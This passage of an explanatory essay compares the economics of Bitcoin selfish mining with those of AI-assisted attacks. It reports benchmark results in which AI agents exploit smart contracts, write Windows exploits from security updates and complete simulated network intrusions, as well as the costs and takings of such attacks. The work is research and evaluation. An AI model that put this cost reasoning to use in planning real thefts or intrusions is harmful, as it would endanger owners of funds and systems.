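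When somebody finds a block, a pool with 35% of the power at γ = 0 is in a tie 11.5% of the time, leads by two 9.5% of the time, and leads by more than two 11.1% of the time. The pool therefore earns about 276 of every 1,000 blocks that anyone finds: 80.2 from ties, 123.4 from leads of two, and 72.0 from longer leads.

| Per 1,000 blocks found, at γ = 0 | 30% pool | 35% pool |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the pool finds | 300 | 350 |
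| Pool's blocks that earn a reward | 215 | 276 |
| Share of its own blocks the pool loses | 28% | 21% |
| Blocks honest miners find | 700 | 650 |
| Honest blocks that earn a reward | 573 | 476 |
| Share of their blocks honest miners lose | 18% | 27% |
| Pool's share of all rewards | 27.3% | 36.7% |

The smaller pool wastes much of the honest miners' work but loses a larger fraction of its own, so it would do better to mine honestly. The larger pool, at 35%, loses a smaller fraction of its work than the honest miners do. Both pools are paid for fewer blocks than they found, and the larger pool gains only in its share of all paid blocks.

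A forum post, *Where does the 33.33% threshold for selfish mining come from?*, rederives the threshold at γ = 0 and checks it with a simulation in which blocks take time to spread through the network. The simulated threshold was slightly higher, between 36% and 37%. In one run, a selfish miner with 40% of the computing power had 46.9% of the blocks after 100 simulated days, compared with 48.4% from the formula.

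Eyal and Sirer thought that γ could be close to 1, because a pool could place many computers around the network to detect rival blocks early and spread its own faster. They proposed that miners who see a tie should pass on both blocks and choose at random which one to build on, which would fix γ at 1/2 and the threshold at one quarter. Some pools already had more than a quarter of Bitcoin's computing power in 2013, and at times one had more than a third.

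They also predicted that a selfish pool would keep growing. Above the threshold, each member's income rises with the size of the pool, so other miners would join to earn more, until the pool had a majority of the computing power. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On profitability of selfish mining*, confirmed the arithmetic but pointed out that miners could join for this reason only if they knew what the pool was doing, and by then the rest of the network would also know and would probably take countermeasures.

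### Better strategies and slower networks

Eyal and Sirer's pool gives up its branch as soon as it falls behind, which is not always the best move. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, calculated the most profitable decision for every combination of secret and public branch lengths, up to a small error. They found that a pool should sometimes keep working on its branch after falling behind. For example, a pool with about a third of the power that has one secret block against two public ones should continue, and give up only when the public branch reaches three.

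This stubbornness adds little income. With exactly a third of the power and γ = 0, where the original strategy breaks even, the best strategy earns 33.7% of rewards. With 47.5% of the power, it earns 80.2%, compared with 78.3% for the original. The threshold at γ = 0 is therefore only slightly below one third, and Sapirshtein and colleagues considered it good news that no strategy could lower it much further. They also found that no strategy can earn more than α/(1 − α) of rewards, because each of the pool's blocks can displace at most one honest block. For a pool with a third of the power, that limit is one half.

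If miners choose at random between tied branches, selfish mining is profitable above 23.2% of the computing power, slightly less than the 25% Eyal and Sirer calculated. The threshold is lower because a pool that has fallen behind can create a tie late, without having prepared a block in advance, and still get half of the honest miners to work on its branch.

All these thresholds assume that a block reaches everyone before anyone finds the next. In reality, blocks take time to travel, and Sapirshtein and colleagues showed that the threshold then vanishes, so a miner of any size can gain by occasionally breaking the rules. Suppose an accidental fork leaves a miner with k − 1 blocks on one branch, while the public branch has k. Under the rules, the miner should abandon its branch. Trying to extend it once more risks losing roughly one more block but could rescue the whole branch, so it is worth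 trying when k is large enough.

For the argument to work, k must be large enough that (k + 1)α² exceeds α, because the miner has to find the next two blocks, which has a probability of about α². This means k + 1 must exceed 1/α, so a miner with 10% of the power would have to wait for an accidental fork about ten blocks long. In 2013, accidental forks of any length happened about once every 60 blocks, so forks this long would be extremely rare and the extra income negligible.

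Selfish mining can also make double spending cheaper. A pool that is already withholding blocks can use its secret branch for a double spend, and if that branch loses, the pool has only paid for what it bought. Sapirshtein and colleagues conclude that any pool that profits from selfish mining can attempt double spends at no cost. For this reason, Nakamoto's analysis could show that such an attack is unlikely to succeed but not that it is expensive.

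### The wait for a profit

The formula for R gives a share of blocks, but miners pay for electricity by the day. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proved that while the puzzle's difficulty stays the same, no strategy earns more per day than honest mining. A miner's machines find blocks at the same rate whatever the owner does with the blocks. An honest miner is paid for every block found, and withholding blocks can only reduce the number that earn a reward. The 35% pool in the example collects 276 rewards in the time it would have collected 350 by mining honestly.

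The profit comes from difficulty adjustment. Bitcoin's software resets the difficulty after every 2,016 blocks in the main chain and doesn't count orphans. When the 35% pool turns a quarter of all blocks into orphans, those 2,016 blocks take 18.6 days instead of 14. The software then makes the puzzle easier, just as it would if a quarter of the computing power had left. Main-chain blocks arrive every ten minutes again, and the pool collects 36.7% of them.

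Grunspan and Pérez-Marco derived a formula for the time to break even, which gives 103 days for this pool. Compared with honest mining, the pool loses about 200 blocks ($50 million at $250,000 per block) before the first adjustment and gains about 2.4 blocks ($600,000) a day afterwards. A pool with 10% of the power and γ = 0.9 needs ten weeks to break even, and one with 1% and γ = 0.99 needs nearly two years. If honest miners split evenly in ties, a pool with about 43% breaks even fastest, in 24 days.

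The objection does not change the thresholds, since Grunspan and Pérez-Marco obtain the same ones for the period after the adjustment. But it makes selfish mining an investment rather than an immediate gain. The pool has to finance weeks of lower income and hope that its share of the computing power doesn't fall, the coin keeps its price and nobody reacts.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proposed removing the profit from selfish mining by counting orphaned blocks when resetting the difficulty. Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *Incentive Attacks in BTC*, doubt that this would make honest mining the best strategy in the long run, because honest miners who lose money can leave.

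Negy, Rizun and Sirer replied in *Selfish Mining Re-Examined* that a pool can recover its money sooner if it stops selfish mining once the difficulty falls. In their version, intermittent selfish mining, the pool withholds blocks until the difficulty falls, mines honestly while it is low, and then starts again. In their example, a pool with 10% of the computing power and γ = 0.9 earns 205 blocks in 15.3 days during the first phase, fewer per day than an honest pool would earn. In the second phase, it earns 202 blocks in 12.8 days. Over both phases, it averages 14.47 blocks a day, compared with 14.40 for honest mining. Negy and colleagues therefore call the early shortfall "a loan rather than a loss". At γ = 0, intermittent selfish mining is profitable for pools with more than 37% of the computing power.

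They called the ten-week figure incorrect, and *Profit lag and alternate network mining* (2020) answered that its critics were confused. The two calculations are compatible. A pool that never stops withholding blocks takes ten weeks to come out ahead, while one that stops at the first difficulty adjustment is ahead after four, but only by about two blocks, or half a percent. Finkbeiner, Shaw and Almashaqbeh (2026), in *When Does Being Selfish Pay Off?*, compared many such combinations and found that alternating between strategies rarely beats the best single strategy in speed or final profit. Ordinary selfish mining typically took tens of weeks to break even.

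Finkbeiner and colleagues also found ways to make the attack easier. A pool that pays other miners to build on its branch can break even up to 15 times sooner. The researchers also tested whether a general-purpose AI agent and a simple decision tree could choose a strategy based on the state of the network. Both reliably found the most profitable one at low cost, so an attacker no longer needs much expertise to choose a strategy.

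According to Doger and Ulukus, people have long regarded the wait for a profit as one of the main reasons nobody had seen selfish mining in practice. They show that a related attack can avoid this wait. Mining pools measure their members' work by collecting partial solutions, which solve an easier version of the full puzzle. A dishonest member can submit partial solutions to earn a share of the pool's income but withhold any full solution. Meanwhile, they use the rest of their machines to mine separately. If the attacker keeps adjusting how they divide their computing power between the two, the attack can be profitable from the start under a wide range of conditions, especially against small pools. Honest miners outside the pool usually gain even more than the attacker.

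### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Other coins adjust their difficulty differently from Bitcoin, which affects how profitable selfish mining is. Davidson and Diamond (2020), in *On the Profitability of Selfish Mining Against Multiple Difficulty Adjustment Algorithms*, simulated several coins' algorithms and found all of them far more vulnerable than Bitcoin's. One of the coins was Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. Monero recalculates its difficulty continually from a moving window of recent blocks, so an attacker gets an easier puzzle without Bitcoin's two-week wait. Its puzzle also suits ordinary processors, which are much easier to find than the specialized machines used to mine Bitcoin.

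In August 2025, another blockchain project, Qubic, announced that it had taken over Monero. Qubic assigns outside tasks to its miners' computers, and it had set them to work on Monero's puzzle. It reported selling the coins they earned to buy back its own token and pay the miners bonuses. The Defiant's *Qubic Overtakes Monero’s Hash Rate in Live “51% Takeover Demo”* presented Qubic's side, including its claim that its computing power had exceeded Monero's average for a sustained period. The article called the method selfish mining and said it could work with as little as 33% to 40% of the power. Ved's *Monero’s Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security* reported that the campaign had rewritten six blocks of Monero's history.

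Qubic's community then paid Deshe, one of its harshest critics, to check the claim. In *The Qubic Minority Report*, Deshe used a key supplied by Qubic to identify its blocks in the 24 hours from noon on 11 August. Qubic had mined 250 of the 699 blocks in the chain, or 36%. Deshe estimated that it had at least 28% of the computing power and probably more than 30%, and considered a majority implausible. Qubic could have had as little as 28% only if it was extremely well connected, since a pool of that size earns 35% of blocks only if γ is close to 1.

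*Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) covers the campaign up to mid-October. Monero's blocks do not show who mined them, so Lee and Kim combined records from Monero's network, traffic from Qubic's own pool and data that Monero users had collected, then checked the result against keys that Qubic released each week. Of the 58,944 blocks they observed, including orphans, Qubic mined 13,782 (23.4%). Its share passed 50% in a few individual hours but never reached 51% over a day or a week. An hour contains only about 30 Monero blocks, so a miner with 35% of the computing power will find at least half of them by luck in about one hour out of fifteen.

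Lee and Kim identified ten periods with many orphans, in which Qubic was probably withholding blocks. Its average share of the power in those periods was 28.3%. They estimated γ at close to zero, because Qubic's blocks tended to reach other miners after the competing ones. The threshold was therefore about one third, above Qubic's share. Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts that Qubic would earn 24.6% of the blocks in the chain. It earned 25.8%, which was still less than its share of the power.

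The campaign also slowed the chain, which made the puzzle easier afterwards, as Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's argument implies. Lee and Kim estimated what the difficulty would otherwise have been and found that the easier puzzle brought Qubic the equivalent of 462 extra blocks in the gaps between the ten periods. Even so, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks over the periods and the gaps that followed them, whereas honest mining with the same computing power would have earned about 11,505, so the campaign reduced its mining income by 4.0%.

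Some of the loss may have come from poor execution. At eleven points in the chain, Qubic's miners produced two blocks with the same predecessor, so Qubic's own blocks competed with each other. In one of the ten periods, Qubic lost all 14 of its ties. Monero users also intercepted messages on Qubic's network, reconstructed some of the secret blocks and tried to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting the messages and later by leaving out the transactions needed to rebuild a block. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the users' efforts affected Qubic's earnings.

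Qubic may have had an aim other than mining income. If it hoped to damage Monero, the effect on the coin's price did not last, since Monero ended the period only 1.0% below its level on 1 August. Qubic's own token fell by 43%. The campaign did bring Qubic a lot of publicity, which its organisers may have valued more than the 460 missing blocks. That publicity would then be part of V in the profit condition, and a loss on mining would not have deterred them.

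### Two different lessons

Selfish mining and majority attacks support different conclusions, though people often cite both as evidence that computing costs do not protect a system. The rule that cost deters only unprofitable attacks comes from the economics of majority attacks and does not depend on selfish mining.

Selfish mining shows that a rule-breaker may profit while spending much less than the designers thought necessary. Nakamoto's argument implied that an attacker would have to spend more than all the honest miners together. A selfish pool with 35% of the computing power can profit while spending only 54% as much as they do. If honest miners split evenly between competing branches when there is a tie, a pool with just over a quarter of the power can profit while spending about a third as much. The designers had considered the cost of rewriting the record but overlooked this cheaper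 way to profit from breaking the rules.

Selfish mining is still expensive. Based on Budish's estimate of the value of Bitcoin's mining machines, a newcomer would need about $6.7 billion worth of them to reach 35% of the computing power, and would then earn less than an honest miner for 15 weeks. The profit also depends on how mining pays. Miners divide a fixed flow of rewards, and one miner's block can cancel another's. This arrangement may have no counterpart in AI, but the first lesson applies to any attack that costs money and offers a reward.

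## What AI-assisted attacks cost and what they bring in

An attacker who pays for an AI model by the token can estimate the cost of each attempt. The chance of success and the proceeds are harder to estimate, because most software flaws have no obvious price and criminals don't disclose what they earn. Smart contracts are an exception, since a flaw in one is worth roughly the amount of money an attacker can use it to take.

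### Programs that hold money

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds coins and pays them out according to rules in its code, which anyone can read. Smart contracts provide trading, lending and other financial services without staff. If the code contains a mistake, an outsider may be able to make the contract pay out other people's money, and nobody reviews the transaction first. In November 2025, an attacker exploited such a mistake to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service.

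In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test built from 405 smart contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. The work came from a joint project of the AI company Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. The test was for agents, which are AI models that can run programs, look at the results and decide what to do next. Each agent got one hour, a contract's code, a private copy of the blockchain and a million simulated coins to trade with. It succeeded if it ended with a gain of at least a tenth of a coin. The researchers converted the gains to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

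Ten models, with eight attempts each at every contract, together robbed 207 of the 405 for a simulated $550 million. Some models' training data might have included accounts of the original thefts, so the researchers also counted only contracts that attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Three of the models took up to $4.6 million from 19 of these contracts (56%). Two contracts accounted for 92% of that money. On one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found more places where the same flaw applied and took $3.5 million. V in the profit condition therefore depends on the attacker's ability as well as on the target.

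Among 48 contracts robbed since the start of 2025, the researchers found almost no correlation between the complexity of the code and the amount lost, which mostly reflected how much the contract held. In Budish's model of Bitcoin, payments to miners have to rise in proportion to the possible gain from an attack. No such link exists between the cost of searching a contract for flaws and the money it holds, so a contract that holds a thousand times as much may cost no more to search.

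None of this shows that such attacks are profitable, because the researchers chose contracts they already knew were faulty, and a real attacker would have to find those contracts first.

### Scanning 2,849 new contracts

To include the cost of searching, Xiao and colleagues turned to recent contracts with no known flaws. From the 9.4 million contracts added to one blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, between April and October 2025, they kept the 2,849 that issued a standard kind of token, had traded in September, had published their source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading on exchanges. Without these simple filters, the AI scan would have covered all 9.4 million contracts and cost about $11.5 million at the same price per contract.

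Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each made one attempt per contract, again in simulation. Both found two flaws, worth $3,694 together. GPT-5 was cheaper to run, at $3,476 for the whole scan, or $1.22 per contract. The chance of success, p, was 2 in 2,849, and the average takings, V, were $1,847, so

**pV = $1.30 per attempt, against C = $1.22**

The scan therefore made a profit of $218, or $109 per exploit and about 8 cents per contract. The table shows that small changes would be enough to alter this result.

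| Change | Cost of the scan | Takings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,476 | $3,694 | $218 |
| Token price rises by 6.3% | $3,694 | $3,694 | $0 |
| Token price doubles | $6,952 | $3,694 | −$3,258 |
| Agent needs 70.2% fewer tokens | $1,036 | $3,694 | $2,658 |
| Token price doubles, and agent needs 70.2% fewer tokens | $2,072 | $3,694 | $1,622 |
| Somebody else exploits the smaller flaw first | $3,476 | about $2,500 | about −$1,000 |

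A price rise of about 6% would have erased the profit. But the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70.2% across four generations of Claude models, so an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money as six months earlier. The caption to the researchers' chart gives a fall of 65.8%, which would mean 2.9 times as many. If efficiency improved 3.4-fold every six months at a steady pace, it would cancel a 6% price rise in about nine days. To keep the cost of an exploit constant, the seller would have to raise the token price 3.4-fold every six months for all customers, including honest ones.

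The comparison is inexact because the 3.4-fold figure describes successful attempts, while nearly all the money in the scan went to attempts that found nothing, and the cost of those may have fallen more slowly. More capable models should also succeed on contracts where earlier ones failed, which raises p, and better filters would avoid many of the hopeless attempts.

The scan's profit also depended heavily on luck, because it came from only two flaws. If GPT-5 had missed either one, the scan would have lost money. If scans of this size find two flaws on average, about 40% of them would find one or none by chance. Timing mattered even more, because the larger flaw was worth about $2,500 on the day of the scan but would have brought in nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take.

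Other people were also looking for such flaws. Four days after the agents found the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. While the researchers were trying to arrange a rescue of the funds exposed by the larger one, an anonymous volunteer recovered the money and returned it to its owners. As more people run such scans, each can expect a smaller share of the takings, which lowers V even if the price of computation stays the same.

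In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 on 12 contracts that attackers had robbed earlier that year. (LLMs, or large language models, are AI models that write text and code.) Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The takings of Anthropic's best models had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5.

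This total, like the earlier $4.6 million, comes from contracts already known to be faulty and does not account for the cost of finding them. The two sums are not directly comparable because the contracts were different and held different amounts. The 12 contracts in the new total yielded an average of $2.9 million each, so an attacker who found one such contract a year could pay for about 2.4 million unsuccessful scans at GPT-5's earlier cost of $1.22 per contract.

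### Paying for the failures

Reports of AI-assisted hacking often give the cost of the attempt that succeeded, which can be very misleading. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described using Mythos Preview to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found a 27-year-old bug that would let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine reachable over a network. The run that found it cost under $50, but the researchers had launched about a thousand runs at a total cost of under $20,000. They noted that the smaller number "only makes sense with full hindsight".

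An attacker pays for failed runs as well as successful ones. If each run costs C and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is C/p. For example, if a run costs $20 and succeeds one time in a thousand, the expected cost of a success is $20,000. Bitcoin miners pay for their failed hashes in the same way. In the smart-contract scan, an attempt cost $1.22 on average, and finding a flaw cost $1,738 on average.

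Even $20,000 would not guarantee a result. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, a thousand runs have a 63% chance, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs, or $60,000. These odds assume that the runs are independent, but the blogger lucavauda argues in *Failure got cheap* that they often are not, because an attacker can learn from failed attempts. The thousand OpenBSD runs also produced several dozen lesser findings, which would have cost only a few hundred dollars each for anyone who could sell or use them.

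A search with so many failures is affordable only if successes are cheap to recognise, as they are in a proof-of-work puzzle. A smart-contract exploit has worked if the agent's balance increases, and software can automatically confirm most memory errors in an operating system. Where an expert has to read every report, wages may cost more than tokens.

### Exploits for flaws that already have a fix

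Attackers can also exploit flaws that have already been fixed, because a security update reveals roughly what was wrong and computers that have not installed it remain vulnerable. Writing a working exploit from an update used to take scarce experts weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) measured the cost of using AI to turn security updates into exploits. The researchers gave several models the updates for 21 flaws in the core of Windows, with three attempts at each. Each flaw could let someone who already has limited access to a computer take full control of it. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws for about $2,200 and built eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit including failed attempts.

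No other model built a complete exploit, although Claude Opus 4.8 could trigger 15 of the flaws. For a customer limited to Opus 4.8, p was zero or close to it, and a larger token budget would probably have led only to more failures. The obstacle for most attackers in June 2026 was therefore lack of access to Mythos Preview, not the $2,000.

An exploit of this kind can work on many computers, unlike an attempt on a smart contract. The earlier formula for a model that an attacker obtains once and uses repeatedly, C = K/N + c, applies here too, with K as the cost of writing the exploit and N as the number of computers attacked. An exploit that costs $2,000 to write adds $200 to the cost of each attack if it is used on ten computers and 20 cents if it is used on ten thousand. N falls as people install the update, but Microsoft's automatic service for organisations takes a week to offer an update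 to 90% of their computers and does not force a restart until day 11. Mythos Preview had finished all eight exploits before the first of those computers would have received the update.

The remaining cost, c, may well be the larger part. The researchers note that attackers in a real campaign also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and they did not price these steps. They also switched off the safeguards that an attacker paying for Anthropic's public models would have to get past.

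### Why small targets become worth attacking

An earlier paper had predicted what would happen as such costs fell. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple formula for an attacker who wants money:

**value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit**

An attack with one large initial cost and many victims is profitable only if the total taken from the victims exceeds that cost. Before AI, the initial cost was mostly skilled labour. Attacking a program with 10,000 users took less work than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Criminals therefore concentrated on popular software. Honest researchers did too, because companies with many users pay the largest rewards for reported flaws.

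Dividing the initial cost by the profit per victim gives the smallest number of victims that makes an attack worthwhile. If each user of a program is worth 25 cents to the attacker, an exploit that costs $20,000 to develop needs 80,000 users, one that costs $1,000 needs 4,000, and one that costs $20 needs 80. Far more programs have a few hundred users than have a hundred thousand, and nobody has checked most of the smaller ones for flaws because it was never worth the time.

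Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined the code of all 200 for $270 and reported 54 possible flaws. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The search therefore cost $90 per serious flaw, not counting the researchers' time. Companies with millions of users were paying an average of $501 for reports of similar flaws, but the value of a flaw depends on how many people it affects. If a flaw that affects a million people is worth $501, one that affects a thousand is worth about 50 cents, and the cost would have to fall about 180-fold for the search to break even. In May 2025, the researchers judged that the attack was not yet viable.

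They expected it to become so because models of a given quality were getting cheaper fast. In another of their tests, GPT-4o mini did better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in a large archive of company emails, for less than a hundredth of the price.

The same archive also illustrates the other half of the formula, profit per victim. Attackers who use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, treat all their victims alike because studying each one would take too much labour. AI models can do some of that work. Searching the archive's roughly half a million emails for passwords cost $60 to $100 with the most economical models and $1.50 with conventional software, but the models found about twice as many passwords. A search for secrets that someone might pay to hide needed a better model and would have cost several thousand dollars for 150 people's email,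 or tens of dollars per person. That is too much to spend on a random victim but very little for a rich one. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers used to choose between many shallow attacks and a few thorough ones, and that cheaper models will let them make many thorough ones.

*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, makes a similar argument about organisations. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces a skilled intruder, however weak its defences, because people with the necessary skills have more valuable targets. Irregular calls this "attacker scarcity". The paper gives no prices, but the profit condition shows why scarcity protected small companies. When a human expert spends a week on one, C includes the income that week would have earned elsewhere. An attacker using a model can instead run another copy and pay only for the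 tokens.

Cheap attempts are also useful against the largest targets. lucavauda had expected falling costs to push attackers towards obscure software, but noted in August 2026 that Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, was still offering up to $7 million for a complete iPhone exploit. At $20 per attempt, an attacker seeking a $7 million payout would break even on average with a one-in-350,000 chance of success per attempt, provided the model can succeed at all.

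### Takings from real crimes

For actual crimes, unlike for the experiments, the takings are sometimes known but the costs almost never are. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that somebody had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025). These figures are for demands rather than payments, but they show how little the token price matters in this kind of crime. If only one of the 17 victims had paid, and paid the lowest amount, the takings would still have averaged about $4,400 per target, enough to buy 440 million tokens for each at $10 per million.

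In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, according to its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The losses came to $893 million, or about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost in all reported internet crime. The table compares average losses for five types of crime, including business email fraud, in which a criminal impersonates a manager or supplier to redirect a payment.

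| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | Average loss | Average loss in all complaints of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Business email fraud | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 | $1,400 |
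| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | $0 | $9,000 |

Most of the money comes from fake investments, which scammers sell through long conversations, without software exploits. Extortion produced two-fifths as many AI-related complaints as investment fraud but less than half a percent of the losses. The ransomware row is weak evidence because it covers only 16 complaints and victims often don't tell the FBI how much they lost.

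The averages do not show that AI makes fraud more lucrative, because they are higher in some rows and lower in others, and the totals also include the AI-related complaints. The FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise AI was involved, so the true AI-related losses are probably larger. Other victims may have mentioned AI even though it made no difference to the outcome.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that scam operations with traceable payments to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million each, while others took $719,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. If AI caused the difference, the tools would be worth buying until they cost a scammer about $2.5 million. But the comparison uses known scammers who bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, according to Investment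 Executive. Large, well-organised groups probably buy such tools more often and would take more money than other scammers even without them.

The number of payments suggests that scammers use AI to reach more victims. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that operations linked to AI received 35.1 transfers a day and the others 3.89. That is nine times the transfers but only 4.5 times the money, so each transfer brought in about half as much, assuming both kinds of operation lasted equally long. This fits the prediction that cheap labour makes it worthwhile to target people who will pay less. Staffing used to limit how many people a scam could talk to at once, but according to The Next Web it is no longer expensive.

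### Keeping the money

A simulated theft ends when the agent's balance goes up, but a real thief still has to turn the coins into spendable money without being traced by the police, and may pay others to do it. Real thieves also don't start with a million free coins to trade with, so they would have to borrow for any exploit that needs a large sum. The owners of a real contract may also notice an attack and stop it, whereas the simulation had nobody to do this.

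The best figures on how much stolen money criminals lose come from conventional fraud. In 2025, an FBI team asked banks to freeze the money from 3,900 thefts, and they froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion, or 58%. For a criminal who expects to lose that share, V falls to 42% of the amount stolen, which lowers the most they can spend on an attack and still profit. But these cases reached the team in time, and the frozen money equalled only about 3% of all reported losses. Roughly three-quarters of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, and banks can usually stop those payments only before the victim buys the coins.

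In the smart-contract scan, a money launderer's fee of 6% of the takings would have wiped out the profit, as would a 6% rise in the token price. Only the price rise would have meant that GPT-5's honest customers paid more too.

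## Whether spending more compute wins, for attackers and defenders

A program's owner and an attacker can both pay for an AI model to search the program for flaws, and the owner can then fix any it finds. Both sides buy tokens from the same sellers. In April 2026, two programmers disagreed about whether the side that buys more tokens wins.

### Outspending the attacker

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig argued that spending more on compute, rather than being clever, decides who wins. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had just reported that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company's network. The models it tested got further the more tokens they used, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt. Breunig concluded that defenders can stay safe only if they use more tokens to find flaws than attackers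 use to exploit them.

Cheaper tokens would not end this race, because prices would fall for both sides and attackers would still spend up to the value of an exploit. Breunig expected programmers to add a stage in which a model searches for flaws until the budget runs out. Widely used open-source software might become safer than private code, since many companies could share the cost of searching it, although attackers would also spend more on such a valuable target. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) explains that Breunig's price of $12,500 per attempt was far too high because it charged every token at the output rate, but the argument does not depend on that price.

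Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, replied that proof of work was the wrong comparison. Anyone who computes enough hashes will eventually solve a hash puzzle, but a model that keeps searching the same code runs out of new lines of thought, and then its ability limits what it finds. His example was the old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had discovered, which arises only when several mistakes combine. Weak models sometimes report one of those mistakes because it resembles a common error, but they don't understand why the combination matters. Somewhat stronger models guess less and so report nothing. He expected those with better models and earlier access to them to win.

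The disagreement is about one number. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in M independent tries is

**1 − (1 − p)ᴹ**

In a hash puzzle, the chance of success per try, p, is 1/2ⁿ for everybody, and the chance of at least one success approaches 100% as the number of tries, M, grows. In a search for flaws, p also depends on the model. A bigger budget helps if p is one in a thousand, as Breunig expected, but makes no difference if p is zero.

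### What a larger budget buys

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with Irregular, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

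AISI's results follow a logarithmic curve, so returns diminish throughout, with each equal gain in success rate requiring another doubling of tokens. Breunig, however, saw no sign of diminishing returns in these results. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. A Bitcoin miner, by contrast, can expect twice as many blocks from twice as much computation.

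In the same example, the model uses an average of 40 million tokens per success with the small budget and 167 million with the large one. An attacker might do better to start again than to keep extending a failing attempt, unless only a long attempt can succeed against the target. AISI found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose because more of the money went to attempts in which the model had already made a fatal mistake.

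The curve alone doesn't settle the dispute. If tasks vary widely in difficulty, each doubling of the budget may let a model solve a few more, whether or not it could ever solve the hardest ones. Giving different models the same budget is a better test.

### The Last Ones

AISI did this with The Last Ones, the simulated attack that had prompted Breunig's essay. The attack takes place on a network of about twenty computers. The model starts on one of them without any passwords and has to complete 32 steps, ending with the theft of a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

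*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no particular skill from the operator. Changing the model made a much larger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. A 59% improvement would have raised GPT-4o's average only to 2.7.

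In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. The tenfold increase to 100 million tokens had added about six steps for Opus 4.6. If another tenfold increase added six more, Opus 4.6 would need a billion tokens to match Mythos Preview's average. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so using it with 100 million tokens would have cost about half as much as using Opus 4.6 with a billion.

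The table shows how many attempts at The Last Ones succeeded in AISI's tests during 2026, each with a budget of 100 million tokens.

| Date of report | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5, early version | 2 of 10 |
| 13 May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| 13 May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (both open-weight) | None |
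| 23 July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| 23 July | The two best publicly released closed models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The results for late April come from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), those for May from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and those for July from Crosley. With only ten attempts each, a difference of one or two successes could easily be luck. The larger improvements came from the models, since the budget did not change.

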